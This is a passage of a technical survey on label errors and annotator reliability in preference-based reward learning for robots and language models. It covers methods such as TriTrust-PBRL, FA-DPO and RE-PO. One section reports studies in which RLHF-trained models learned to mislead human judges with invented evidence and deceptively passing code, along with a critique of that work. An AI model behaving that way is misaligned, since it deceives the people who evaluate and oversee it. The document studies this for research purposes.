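Most projects employ more than one annotator, so a designer can check annotators against each other. The designer can collect several labels for each pair and take the majority, or record who gave each label and estimate how reliable each annotator is. Both approaches depend on annotators making different mistakes.

### Majority votes

Suppose each annotator mislabels 30% of the pairs, independently of the others. The majority vote of three annotators is wrong when at least two of them err, which happens on 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of the pairs. With five annotators, the majority is wrong on 16.3%.

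The improvement comes entirely from unanimous votes. When three annotators all agree, they are wrong 7% of the time, but a two-to-one majority is wrong 30% of the time, the same rate as a single label. Training on the vote shares instead of the majority answer preserves this difference. The designer can ask a third annotator only when the first two disagree, which gives the same majorities with an average of 2.42 labels per pair.

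Labelling the same pair more than once leaves fewer labels for other pairs. The table shows three ways to allocate 1,500 labels with a 30% error rate. The last column applies the label-cost formula for near-tied pairs.

| Labels per pair | Pairs labelled | Wrong majorities | Equivalent number of clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 30% | 240 |
| 3 | 500 | 21.6% | 161 |
| 5 | 300 | 16.3% | 136 |

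By this measure, labelling new pairs is better than relabelling the same ones. But the formula understates the harm when a neural network memorises wrong labels. In Cheng and colleagues' Walker experiments, PEBBLE scored slightly higher with 500 labels at 20% errors than with 1,000 at 30%, so cleaner labels can make up for having fewer of them. Taking the majority of three labels per pair, however, leaves only a third as many labelled pairs, rather than half, and lowers a 30% error rate only to about 22% if the errors are independent.

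Majority votes also fail when people share a misconception. Suppose 70% of people miss the same detail, such as the hidden football, on a fifth of the pairs, and each label on the other pairs has a 20% chance of being wrong through a random slip. A single label is still wrong 30% of the time, but a majority of three is now wrong on 24% of the pairs and a majority of five on 21%. With more annotators, the error rate approaches 20%, because the majority gets every pair with the hidden detail wrong. Metcalf and colleagues had 50 people judge each pair, and the majority still often contradicted the reference reward.

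Giving every vote equal weight also wastes information when annotators differ in quality. If an expert is wrong 5% of the time and two novices 40% of the time, the majority of the three is wrong on 18% of the pairs, so the designer would do better to ignore the novices. For independent errors, the best weight for a vote is ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is that person's error rate. This gives the expert a weight of 2.9 and each novice 0.4. Someone who is wrong 90% of the time gets −2.2, so their vote counts as evidence for the other clip.

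### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The designer can measure error rates by mixing in questions with known answers. But Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, point out that such questions are costly and that many projects have none. Agreement between annotators can take their place. For two people with independent errors, the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is

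(1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂)

Suppose three annotators err independently at rates of 10%, 20% and 40%. Their pairwise agreement scores (the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement) are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. The designer can calculate from these scores alone that 1 − 2ε₁ = √(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8, so the first annotator's error rate is 10%. But error rates of 90%, 80% and 60% would produce the same scores, so the designer has to assume that most annotators are right more often than wrong. Shared misconceptions also raise the scores and make annotators look more reliable than they are.

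The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It estimates the correct labels from the votes, then each person's error rates from those labels, and repeats until the estimates settle. Crowd-BT (2013) combines a reliability estimate of this kind with the Bradley–Terry model. Let q be the probability that an annotator reports the preference that the model predicts instead of its opposite, and let Δ be the reward gap between clips A and B. Then the probability of a vote for A is

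q σ(Δ) + (1 − q) σ(−Δ)

This is the formula for random slips with a separate slip rate, 1 − q, for each annotator. A reliable annotator has a q near 1, one who guesses has a q of ½, and one who reverses every label has a q of 0.

The other common model gives each annotator a signed coefficient α, which is a personal rationality coefficient:

σ(α Δ)

As with β, zero means guessing and a negative value means reversal.

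The two models differ most on pairs where one clip is clearly better. When the gap is 1, a Crowd-BT annotator with q = 0.8 and a signed-coefficient annotator with α = 0.57 both choose the better clip 64% of the time. When the gap is 5, the Crowd-BT annotator is wrong 20% of the time and the other 5%. Crowd-BT therefore suits annotators who sometimes press the wrong key, and the signed coefficient suits those who have trouble judging clips of similar quality.

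Shejole and colleagues estimate the signed coefficients by alternating between two steps. First, the program calculates each annotator's coefficient from the current reward gaps between the clips they chose and the clips they rejected. Suppose someone judged ten pairs, each with a reward gap of 2, and chose the better clip eight times. The first estimate of their coefficient is 0.6, which rises to 0.69 with repeated calculation. The coefficient would be 0 if they had made five correct choices, and the first estimate would be −0.6 if they had made two. The program then recalculates the rewards using these coefficients, so that a vote from a trusted annotator counts for more.

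The gain was small on real crowds. In one dataset, 4,091 workers compared photographs of faces and chose the older person, so Shejole and colleagues could check the rankings against the true ages. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model ordered 79.01% of the pairs correctly, and the model with signed coefficients ordered 79.21% correctly. In a smaller dataset on the difficulty of reading passages, the figures were 68.0% and 69.6%, and Crowd-BT did best with 70.0%.

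The organisers of the face dataset had already removed workers who failed on obvious pairs, so few bad annotators remained. Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, who made up as much as 44% of the workforce. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side of the screen, and others reversed their answers. The ordinary model's accuracy dropped substantially. The signed models held up best, followed by Crowd-BT. Modelling reliability seems to protect mainly against annotators whom a screening test would also have caught. These experiments also rank a fixed set of items, so a wrong reward can't lead an agent to new behaviour as it does in reinforcement learning.

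Estimates of reliability can be poor when there are only two possible answers. *REALM* (2026), which estimates annotators' expertise while fine-tuning a language model, ranked the annotators correctly but rated the reliable one at only 0.28 out of 1 on a two-choice task.

### Why pooled labels distort the reward

Pooled labels from annotators with different rationality coefficients don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, even if each annotator follows it perfectly, so one average coefficient can't describe a mixed group exactly. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites a general proof of this by Shirali and colleagues.

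Suppose segments A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Half of the labels on each pair come from an annotator with β = 3 and half from one with β = 0.2. At a gap of 1, the two annotators prefer the better segment 95% and 55% of the time, or 75% on average, which corresponds to a fitted gap of 1.10. At a gap of 2, the average is 80% and the fitted gap is 1.37. The fitted gaps from A to B and from B to C add up to 2.21, but the fitted gap from A to C is 1.37. No single reward function fits all three gaps, and large gaps are compressed relative to small ones, as they are with random slips.

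The distortion is worse if the annotators judge different kinds of pairs. In the walking robot example, the true reward is speed plus uprightness. If the careful annotator sees only pairs that differ in speed, and the careless one sees only pairs that differ in uprightness, a reward model that treats their labels alike learns a weight of 3 for speed and 0.2 for uprightness. It therefore values speed 15 times as much as uprightness, and more labels won't correct this.

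Giving each annotator a separate coefficient doesn't solve this problem by itself. The labels determine only the product of the coefficient and the reward weight, so the learner can't distinguish a careless second annotator from a low reward weight on uprightness. It can if both annotators judge some of the same pairs.

### TriTrust-PBRL

Hosseini and colleagues build signed coefficients into PEBBLE and call their method TriTrust-PBRL, or TTP. Each annotator k has a trust value α, and all annotators share one neural reward model R. TTP learns both by minimising the loss

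−Σ [ y · log σ(α ΔR) + (1 − y) · log(1 − σ(α ΔR)) ]

The sum runs over all annotators and the pairs each one labelled. ΔR is the learned reward gap between the two clips, and y is 1 if the annotator chose the first clip. If every α is 1, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

For a single label, the slope of the loss with respect to trust is

(σ(α ΔR) − y) · ΔR

Suppose the reward model ranks two clips correctly and gives the better one a reward 2 higher than the other. When trust in an annotator is zero, the slope of the loss with respect to trust is −1 if the annotator votes for the better clip and +1 if they vote for the worse one. Training moves trust against the slope, so trust rises for a reliable annotator and falls below zero for one who usually picks the worse clip. If an annotator guesses, the votes cancel out on average and trust stays at zero.

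If a guessing annotator's trust has risen to 1 by chance, a vote for the better clip gives a slope of −0.24 and a vote for the worse one gives +1.76. The average slope is +0.76, so training lowers the trust again. At a trust of −1, the average slope is −0.76, so training raises it.

Negative trust makes a reversed annotator's labels useful. When the annotator chooses clip B over clip A, the loss is lowest if the reward model ranks A higher. TTP therefore trains on the opposite of the label, without determining whether that particular label is wrong.

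Hosseini and colleagues modified this loss because the learned reward barely changes when all trust values are small, and a few annotators can dominate it if their trust grows without limit. TTP therefore squeezes every trust value into the range from −1 to 1 and divides it by the largest one, so at least one annotator always has full weight. It also multiplies each annotator's part of the reward loss by the size of their trust. A guessing annotator whose trust has fallen to 0.2 then has about 4% of the influence of a fully trusted one instead of 20%. When TTP calculates the change in either the reward or the trust values, it holds the other fixed.

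In a test on Walker with two reliable annotators, two who guessed and one who reversed the labels, the full method reached a return of about 950. Without the extra weighting by trust, it levelled off at around 550. Another version, which Hosseini and colleagues label Dawid–Skene, used Crowd-BT's formula instead of signed trust. It reached about 850 and later fell to around 700.

#### Which way is up

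As with a single annotator, an overall reversal can't be detected from the loss, because the loss depends only on α times ΔR. With four annotators, the labels may fit two opposite explanations. In one, three annotators are reliable and the fourth reverses the labels. In the other, only the fourth is reliable, the other three reverse the labels, and the robot should do the opposite of what the majority's labels favor.

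Whether TTP learns the right reward or the wrong one depends on its starting point. At first, the reward model gives every clip the same reward and TTP trusts all the annotators equally, so the first update works like a vote. If reliable annotators outnumber reversed ones, the reward moves in the right direction, TTP increases its trust in the reliable annotators, and their labels push the reward further in that direction. If reversed annotators outnumber reliable ones, the same process settles on the wrong reward.

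Hosseini and colleagues tested this without a robot, using 500 artificial trajectories with known rewards. Four scripted annotators each labelled their own set of 256 pairs. The table shows how often, over 200 runs, the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true reward.

| Annotators | Reward model starts at zero | Reward model starts with large random values |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one guessing | 100% | 18% |
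| Three reliable, one reversed | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With large random starting values, the reward model ranks some behaviors above others before it is trained on any labels, and the learner places more trust in annotators who happen to agree with those rankings. Moderate starting values, comparable to those of an ordinary neural network, did little harm.

Hosseini and colleagues tested every combination of reliable, guessing and reversed annotators in a group of ten. The method found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and did about as well as chance when the two were equal in number. Reliable annotators therefore don't have to be a majority, although a large share of guessing annotators can make the result less clear when the numbers of reliable and reversed annotators are close.

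TTP also gave a negative trust value closer to zero to an annotator who reversed preferences but chose less consistently. An annotator who switched at random between reliable and reversed answers ended up with a value near zero, as a guesser would.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that if shared comparisons link all the annotators, the labels determine the reward except for an added constant, its scale and its sign. These experiments did not meet that condition, because no two annotators judged the same pair and only the shared reward model connected them. The example of speed and uprightness shows why relying on the model alone could fail if annotators see very different kinds of clips. A few shared pairs would be an easy safeguard.

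#### Results on control tasks

In the main experiments, three of the four annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model and the fourth reversed it. On the robot-arm task Sweep Into, TTP reached a success rate of about 85%, roughly twice that of RIME, while PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. On Cheetah, TTP reached a return of about 800, against at most 570 for the other methods. It also did much better than PEBBLE at opening a door. When the fourth annotator guessed instead of reversing, all the methods learned Sweep Into and the differences were smaller.

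The comparison favours TTP because TTP has a record of who gave each label. RIME and MCP treat all labels as coming from one source and weren't designed for an annotator who is consistently wrong. The results show that such a record can be very valuable, but not that TTP makes the best use of it.

An annotator who consistently reverses the labels can be more useful than one who guesses. Hosseini and colleagues trained an agent on the Walker task with five annotators, two of whom were reliable and two of whom guessed. With 500 labels, the return was 533 if the fifth annotator reversed the labels and 263 if the fifth also guessed. They compared four combinations of annotators, and the reversing annotator gave the better result in three of them. The average gain was 98 points with 500 labels and 36 with 1,000, and it disappeared by 3,000 labels. The evidence is weak because each combination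 had only five runs, but it matches what the theory predicts.

All the annotators in these experiments are programs with a fixed coefficient. Nobody has shown that real groups contain people who reverse their answers so reliably. Someone who misreads the instructions or confuses the two buttons might reverse their answers for a while but would probably notice, and a single trust value can't represent that change. The small gains on the face and reading datasets suggest that labels from ordinary crowds need less correction.

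### Annotators who are good at some things

A single trust value per annotator also fails if an annotator's reliability depends on what they are judging. An annotator who judges speed well but guesses about posture gets a middling value for both, so the reward model learns too little from their useful labels on speed and too much from their random labels on posture.

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) replaces the constant β with a function of the two clips. Each of its four scripted annotators has a speciality, and the annotator's β is highest there and falls with distance from it. If two clips belong to different specialities, there may be no annotator who can compare them well.

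PEBBLE was trained on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making Walker walk. The table shows average returns and standard deviations over five runs.

| Who labels the pair | How the program picks pairs | Pole | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random annotator | Reward models disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert annotator | Reward models disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert annotator | Clips are similar | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
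| Most expert annotator | Both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Sending each pair to the most expert annotator more than tripled the return on Walker. The gain on the pole task is less certain because it is under twice its standard error. Pairing similar clips keeps both within one speciality, but such pairs may give the reward model little information, which could explain the lower score on the pole task.

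The program in this experiment was given every annotator's exact expertise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman present the results as a sign of what current methods lose, and acknowledge that with real people the program would first have to estimate expertise.

According to Hosseini and colleagues, the method in *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (Czempin et al., 2025) learns a neural reward model together with a coefficient for each annotator that can vary with the situation. It applies to one-step decisions with recorded data, assumes that no annotator reverses their labels, and uses a set of trusted labels to choose which version of the model to keep.

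The trusted labels may matter a great deal, because modeling expertise flexibly makes the reward harder to identify. The learner can again infer from the labels only the product of expertise and the reward gap. If all the annotators are poor at judging posture, their votes on it are close to even, and the learner can't tell this from posture being unimportant. Comparing annotators shows who judges posture better, but not whether anyone judges it well.

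### Choosing whom to ask

If annotators differ, a program can choose both the next pair and who judges it. The most reliable annotator isn't always the best choice. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) show in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a less rational annotator can be more informative about the size of a reward gap. That size matters in choices such as the earlier one between a safe action and a gamble.

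The table shows how much information one answer gives the program in two cases. In the first, the gap between two clips is known to be 1, but either clip could be the better one. In the second, clip A is known to be better, by either 0.5 or 2. In each case the program assigns equal probability to the two possibilities, so 1 bit would determine which is correct.

| Annotator | Which clip is better? | How much better is A? |
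|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.16 bits | 0.07 bits |
| β = 5 | 0.94 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Never makes mistakes | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A perfect annotator always chooses A, the better clip, so the program can't use that choice to distinguish a gap of 0.5 from a gap of 2. An annotator with β = 1 chooses the worse clip 38% of the time at a gap of 0.5 and 12% of the time at a gap of 2, so a vote for the worse clip suggests that the gap is small.

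Barnett and colleagues' method represents uncertainty about the reward as a probability distribution. For each annotator, it calculates how accurate the distribution is likely to be after one more answer, and it asks the annotator with the best expected result. They tested it on simulated restaurant recommendations with three features (cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food) and 21 annotators with rationality coefficients from 0 to 4. After 100 questions, averaged over 100 runs, its estimate of the reward was more accurate than the one learned by always asking the most rational annotator. The method asked highly rational annotators at first, to learn which features were good or bad, and less rational ones later, to learn how much each feature mattered.

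The method requires each annotator's coefficient, because without it the method can't distinguish a small reward gap from a careless annotator. It also calculates exact probabilities for three weights, which isn't possible for a neural network. Robotics usually provides few labels, so a reward model there is probably still learning which clips are better. The poor results with B-Pref's Stoc annotator suggest that a rational annotator is the right one to ask at that stage.

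Freedman and colleagues also have the learner decide when to ask an expert. In their main example, a program recommends conferences to a student who wants to read relevant papers. Each day, it either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors to compare two types of paper. One professor answers at random, one has β = 0.01, and one has β = 50. The program must learn how relevant each type of paper is, not just how the types rank. For example, if applied papers are worth 8 points, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, the best conference has mostly applied papers. If applied papers are worth only 6, the ranking is the same, but a conference with mostly benchmark papers is better.

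The Active Teacher Selection algorithm simulates possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected value. It earned more than programs that asked questions during the first 50, 100 or 200 days and then stopped. It also did better when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. With random professors, it usually failed to find the best conference.

The fixed schedules are a fairly weak baseline, because those programs could ask only the professor with β = 0.01. That professor prefers applied papers to theory papers, a gap of 7 points, only 52% of the time. To distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 1, a program would need about 10,000 of this professor's answers before the expected difference even equaled the sampling error, and each run lasted only 1,000 days. The example therefore overstates how useful a very careless annotator is. Such an annotator's mistakes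 are informative only if their frequency changes noticeably with the reward gap.

Asking an expert can also cost more than the answer is worth. In a second example, Freedman and colleagues simulated a vaccine trial in which medical tests of varying price and accuracy replaced the professors. A program that gave patients randomly chosen vaccines and never paid for a test earned slightly more than Active Teacher Selection, although it never identified the best vaccine.

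### When a minority has different values

All the reliability methods above assume that every annotator is trying to report the same reward. Freedman and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and leave how to combine different values to social choice theory, the study of collective decisions.

Suppose three of five careful annotators want a robot to walk fast and two want it to walk smoothly. When the faster of two walks is also the rougher one, a majority vote always favours it. Pooling all the labels instead gives the faster walk 60% of the votes and a fitted reward gap of 0.41, which partly reflects the disagreement.

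TTP could treat the minority worse than a majority vote does. If speed and smoothness are unrelated in the clips, the two annotators' labels are close to random relative to a learned reward that favours speed, and TTP's trust in them falls towards zero. If faster walks are usually rougher, their labels consistently contradict the learned reward and TTP's trust in them becomes negative, so every vote they cast for a smooth walk lowers the reward for smoothness.

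*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimates each person's reliability from the votes and combines the votes into one label per pair before it trains the reward model. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the method can also detect minority viewpoints, and everybody labels every pair in its experiments. Minority viewpoints are detectable because two people who share a standard agree with each other more often than two people who guess. Having everybody label every pair multiplies the labeling work by the number of people.

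*Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue et al., 2023) describes a way to make learning more stable without estimating how reliable each person is. The reward model converts behaviour into a compact internal code, and training keeps the distribution of these codes close to a fixed one, so that contradictory labels change the reward less abruptly. The method also combines several reward models according to their confidence. It still produces a single reward for people who may want different things.

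Agreement between annotators can distinguish those with a minority preference from careless ones, but not from people who misunderstood the task in the same way. Two annotators who want a slow walk and two who think they are supposed to pick the worse clip may give identical labels on pairs of clips that differ in speed. Inverting the labels would correct the misunderstanding but misrepresent the annotators who want a slow walk, and the designer can only tell the two groups apart by asking them.

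## Comparison errors in the training of language models

In language model training, annotators compare two written answers to the same prompt instead of two clips of a robot. No benchmark supplies a reference reward for a helpful answer, so wrong labels are harder to define. Two careful people may choose differently because one wants a short reply and the other a thorough one, and *Diverging Preferences* showed that such disagreements are common. Researchers count errors by comparing annotators with specialists, using questions with known answers, or using a large reward model as the reference reward.

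The policy also starts from a better position. A simulated robot has to learn to walk from nothing, but a language model can already write competent answers before anyone compares them. Training therefore looks for the policy with the highest value of

expected reward − τ · divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and τ sets how closely training holds the policy to its starting point. (Most papers call this weight β, but it has nothing to do with the rationality coefficient.)

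### How comparisons train the model directly

For any reward r, the best policy under this penalty has a known form. It multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this relation in reverse. If π is the trained policy and π₀ the starting model, the reward of answer A is τ ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula:

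P(A over B) = σ( τ ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − τ ln[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

DPO minimises the usual cross-entropy loss with this probability, so every label changes the language model directly.

Suppose the starting model gives two answers the same probability, the better one has a reward 1 higher, and τ is 0.5. With unlimited error-free labels, the trained model chooses the better answer 88% of the time. If annotators reverse 10% of their labels at random, the fitted reward gap shrinks to 0.78 and the model chooses the better answer 83% of the time.

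The starting model limits the damage from some errors. If it is 10,000 times as likely to produce a sensible answer as a nonsensical one, and wrong labels produce a fitted reward gap of 1 in favour of the nonsense, the trained model is still about 1,350 times as likely to produce the sensible answer. The starting model offers no such protection when both answers are plausible, such as a correct explanation and an equally fluent wrong one.

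### How often annotators disagree

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collected error rates from earlier work in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They counted a label as wrong if it contradicted the ground truth, such as a domain expert's preference. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, crowd workers were wrong on 19 to 37% of comparisons and language models acting as judges on 15 to 34%. Reward models were wrong on 21 to 27% of pairs of summaries and about 36% of Meta's helpfulness and safety comparisons. Later papers often repeat the overall figure of 20 to 40%. This figure probably overstates how careless annotators are, since disagreeing with a specialist can be a matter of taste.

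Annotators can also make the same mistakes as one another. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked students with Python experience to judge whether programs were correct. The students' judgments correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the results of a full set of tests. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two students would have been about 0.49², or 0.24. The students apparently missed the same faults, perhaps because they usually checked a program with only two or three simple tests.

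The newest estimates come from Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They inferred each annotator's reliability from agreement with the others, without an answer key. On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, the average reliability was 0.646. The score averages how often an annotator recognises a better first answer, a better second answer and a tie, so it is not quite the same as 65% accuracy. Someone who ignored the content would score 0.33, not 0.5. Most people scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and most of the few who scored below 0.4 had labelled very little.

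On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first annotations as one person's, all the second annotations as another's, and so on. The scores therefore describe six positions in a list, each of which may combine labels from different people.

### Adding errors on purpose

Gao and colleagues also measured how label errors affect training. Their reference reward was an 11-billion-parameter model they had trained on human preferences. The policy, a 770-million-parameter language model called T5-Large, wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. Scripted annotators labelled the pairs with error rates from 5% to 50%. One flipped labels at random, one followed the Bradley–Terry model, and one compared rewards that contained normally distributed errors.

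The win rate is the share of prompts on which the trained policy's answer had a higher reference reward than the starting model's. Below an error rate of 30%, raising the error rate by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points on both summarisation and dialogue. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The formula for the number of labels needed predicts this pattern, since going from 40% to 45% errors quadruples that number. Later papers often quote the 30-point loss without saying that it occurs only when labels are close to random.

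With 45% of the comparison labels wrong, the trained policy still beat the starting model more than half the time, but at 50%, where the labels are random, it lost more often than it won. Unlimited random labels would leave the policy unchanged because the learned differences in reward would all be zero, but a finite number moves it in random directions.

Keeping the policy closer to the starting model didn't reduce the damage and sometimes lowered the win rate. This is less surprising given that both answers in every pair came from the starting model, so neither was implausible.

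Dropping pairs with small reward gaps helped against the two annotators whose errors are concentrated in those pairs, even when the threshold removed more than half of all pairs. It didn't help against random flips, which are as common on wide gaps as on narrow ones. Gao and colleagues calculated the gaps from the reference reward, which a designer doesn't have, so the benefit in practice is likely to be smaller.

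### The instance-dependent flipping loss

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the three kinds of error did similar harm when they occurred at the same rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports very different results for errors that depend on the content of the pair.

FA-DPO puts DPO's probability for the observed label into the formula for random slips. A small logistic model predicts a flip probability for each pair from features of the two answers, replacing the single slip rate for all labels. The features are the average and difference of the answers' lengths, of their probabilities under the language model, and of the rewards that DPO implies for them. Training first fits the flip model for a while, then alternates between updating it and updating the language model.

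In FA-DPO, a flip probability of 10% reduces a label's pull on the reward gap from 0.50 to 0.40 if the language model gives that label a probability of 50%, and from 0.99 to 0.07 if the model gives it 1%. At a flip probability of 50%, the label has no influence, and above 50%, FA-DPO trains on the opposite label.

To create errors, Xu and colleagues reversed every pair to which a randomly initialised model of the same kind gave a flip probability of at least 80%. They adjusted this model to reach the error rate they wanted. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of clean test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly, followed by its percentage win rate against the starting model, as judged by another language model. Robust DPO is DPO with a loss corrected for one known error rate.

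| Model and data | Flipped labels | DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2 / 67.0 | 70.1 / 65.6 | 73.1 / 66.9 |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9 / 64.4 | 47.7 / 57.8 | 70.8 / 69.8 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 0% | 98.9 / 87.0 | 96.8 / 77.3 | 99.6 / 88.7 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 10% | 93.5 / 34.1 | 96.7 / 82.8 | 99.2 / 88.9 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6 / 26.9 | 56.8 / 54.1 | 98.8 / 78.6 |
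| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 65.0 / 56.1 | 64.0 / 55.9 | 78.9 / 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 62.1 / 35.4 | 63.1 / 36.7 | 78.5 / 59.0 |

Reversing 10% of the labels in HH_Golden cut DPO's win rate from 87% to 34%, although the model still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly. Gao and colleagues had found no comparable effect at 10%. Here the errors covered whole groups of similar pairs, leaving no correct labels in those groups to counteract them. Xu and colleagues also point out that the preferred and rejected answers in HH_Golden come from clearly different distributions, which makes it easy for a model to learn the wrong one.

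A model can also rank responses poorly but write good ones. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, a model trained with DPO ranked pairs hardly better than chance but still had a win rate of 64%.

FA-DPO's recovery was near-perfect in large part because the simulated errors followed a fixed rule, most of which it could learn from the lengths of the answers alone. The results with no added flips better indicate how useful it is against real labeling errors. In that test, it ranked 2.3% more of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly than the next-best method but had no advantage in win rate.

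The flip model also has to learn to separate errors from preferences. If people usually vote for the longer answer, training can fit these votes either as a real preference for detail or as frequent flips on pairs of unequal length. The initial fitting of the flip model seems to matter for this reason. In one setting on HH_Golden with 20% flips, skipping this initial fitting lowered ranking accuracy from 98% to 77% and the win rate from 83% to 53%.

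### When the wrong answer is more convincing

The label flips in these experiments don't depend on how hard the question is to answer. In practice, an annotator who can't check an answer has to rely on visible features such as its length, how confident it sounds and whether it agrees with the annotator's own opinion. A policy that maximises approval may then learn to give answers that sound right, whether or not they are.

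Wen and colleagues tested this with two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and students had ten minutes to check it. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct judgments. They used three training rewards: a general reward model they trained on votes from the website Chatbot Arena, a reward model specific to the story questions, and, for programs, whether the code passed the two simplest tests.

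The policies barely improved at the tasks, but people approved of their answers more often.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before → after | Rise in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Stories, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points |

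After training, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote harder-to-read programs that passed the judges' own tests but still contained errors.

A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training setup. The program cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of them no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, not the story. Because the policy could not learn the right answer and the reward could not depend on it, the policy could learn little except to argue more persuasively. When the critique's researchers repeated the training, the policy chose the same option, either A or B, in about 98% of cases.

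They then repeated the general-reward experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the learned reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy couldn't improve, but the original decline must also have depended on the older model or another detail of the setup. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, but nobody has rerun that experiment with complete prompts.

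The critique did not repeat the human study, so the measurements of people still stand. Readers given three minutes accepted many more wrong answers from one model than from another. However, the study is no longer convincing evidence that ordinary training produces a model whose wrong answers people accept more often. It still shows what can happen when the reward carries no information about correctness, as with an annotator who never sees the football.

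### Allowing for what the annotator could judge

If errors grow with difficulty, a designer can give less weight to labels on questions that annotators probably couldn't judge. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan call this reliability-aware preference learning. An early version, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjusts the Bradley–Terry model according to how well each label is likely to match the annotator's true preference.

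A simple way to account for annotators being less reliable on some questions is to give each pair of answers its own rationality coefficient. Suppose annotators compare a correct but hesitant answer with a confident wrong one, and choose the correct one 90% of the time on easy questions and 30% on hard ones. If half the questions are hard, the correct answer gets 60% of the votes and the fitted reward gap is only 0.41. Lowering the coefficient from 1 to 0.1 on the hard questions raises the gap to 1.95, close to the 2.20 that the easy questions alone would give.

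In a test with annotators who were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model put more value on important qualities such as factual accuracy than existing methods did. The approach needs an estimate of reliability from outside the labels, for the same reason that comparisons alone can't determine β. It also assumes that annotators do no worse than chance. The people in the example are wrong 70% of the time on the hard questions, and a small positive coefficient reduces the weight of their votes but doesn't correct them.

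Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, simulated unreliable supervision with small language models and people working under time limits. They argue that repeatedly improving the training labels helps more than optimising for the comparisons.

### RE-PO and RGPO

Two methods instead estimate how reliable each annotator is. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine the Crowd-BT formula with DPO. If an annotator's reliability is η and the language model gives the observed label a probability of p, the chance that the label is right is

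w = ηp / (ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p))

RE-PO trains the model towards w, the estimated probability that a label is correct, instead of towards 1. It then moves its estimate of each annotator's reliability, η, towards the average w of that annotator's labels. If the model gives the labelled preference a probability of p = 0.05 and the annotator has η = 0.8, the size of the gradient with respect to the reward gap falls from 0.95 to 0.12. Early in training, p is near one half for every label, so w is close to η and the method behaves like label smoothing.

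Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the language model's probabilities already match people's true preferences. This is a strong assumption, since the purpose of the training is to learn those preferences. In experiments with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, RE-PO generally improved DPO and three related methods, by up to 7.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

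RGPO, Huang and colleagues' method, requires several labels per pair. It uses Dawid and Skene's method to estimate how often each annotator reports A, B or a tie for each possible true label. It then infers the most probable true label for every pair, drops the ties, and gives pairs more weight when reliable annotators agree. With equally reliable annotators and the standard setting, a five-to-nothing vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote 0.51, so contested pairs that are kept still count for more than half as much as unanimous ones.

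The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the length of the answers. SimPO and IPO are variants of DPO.

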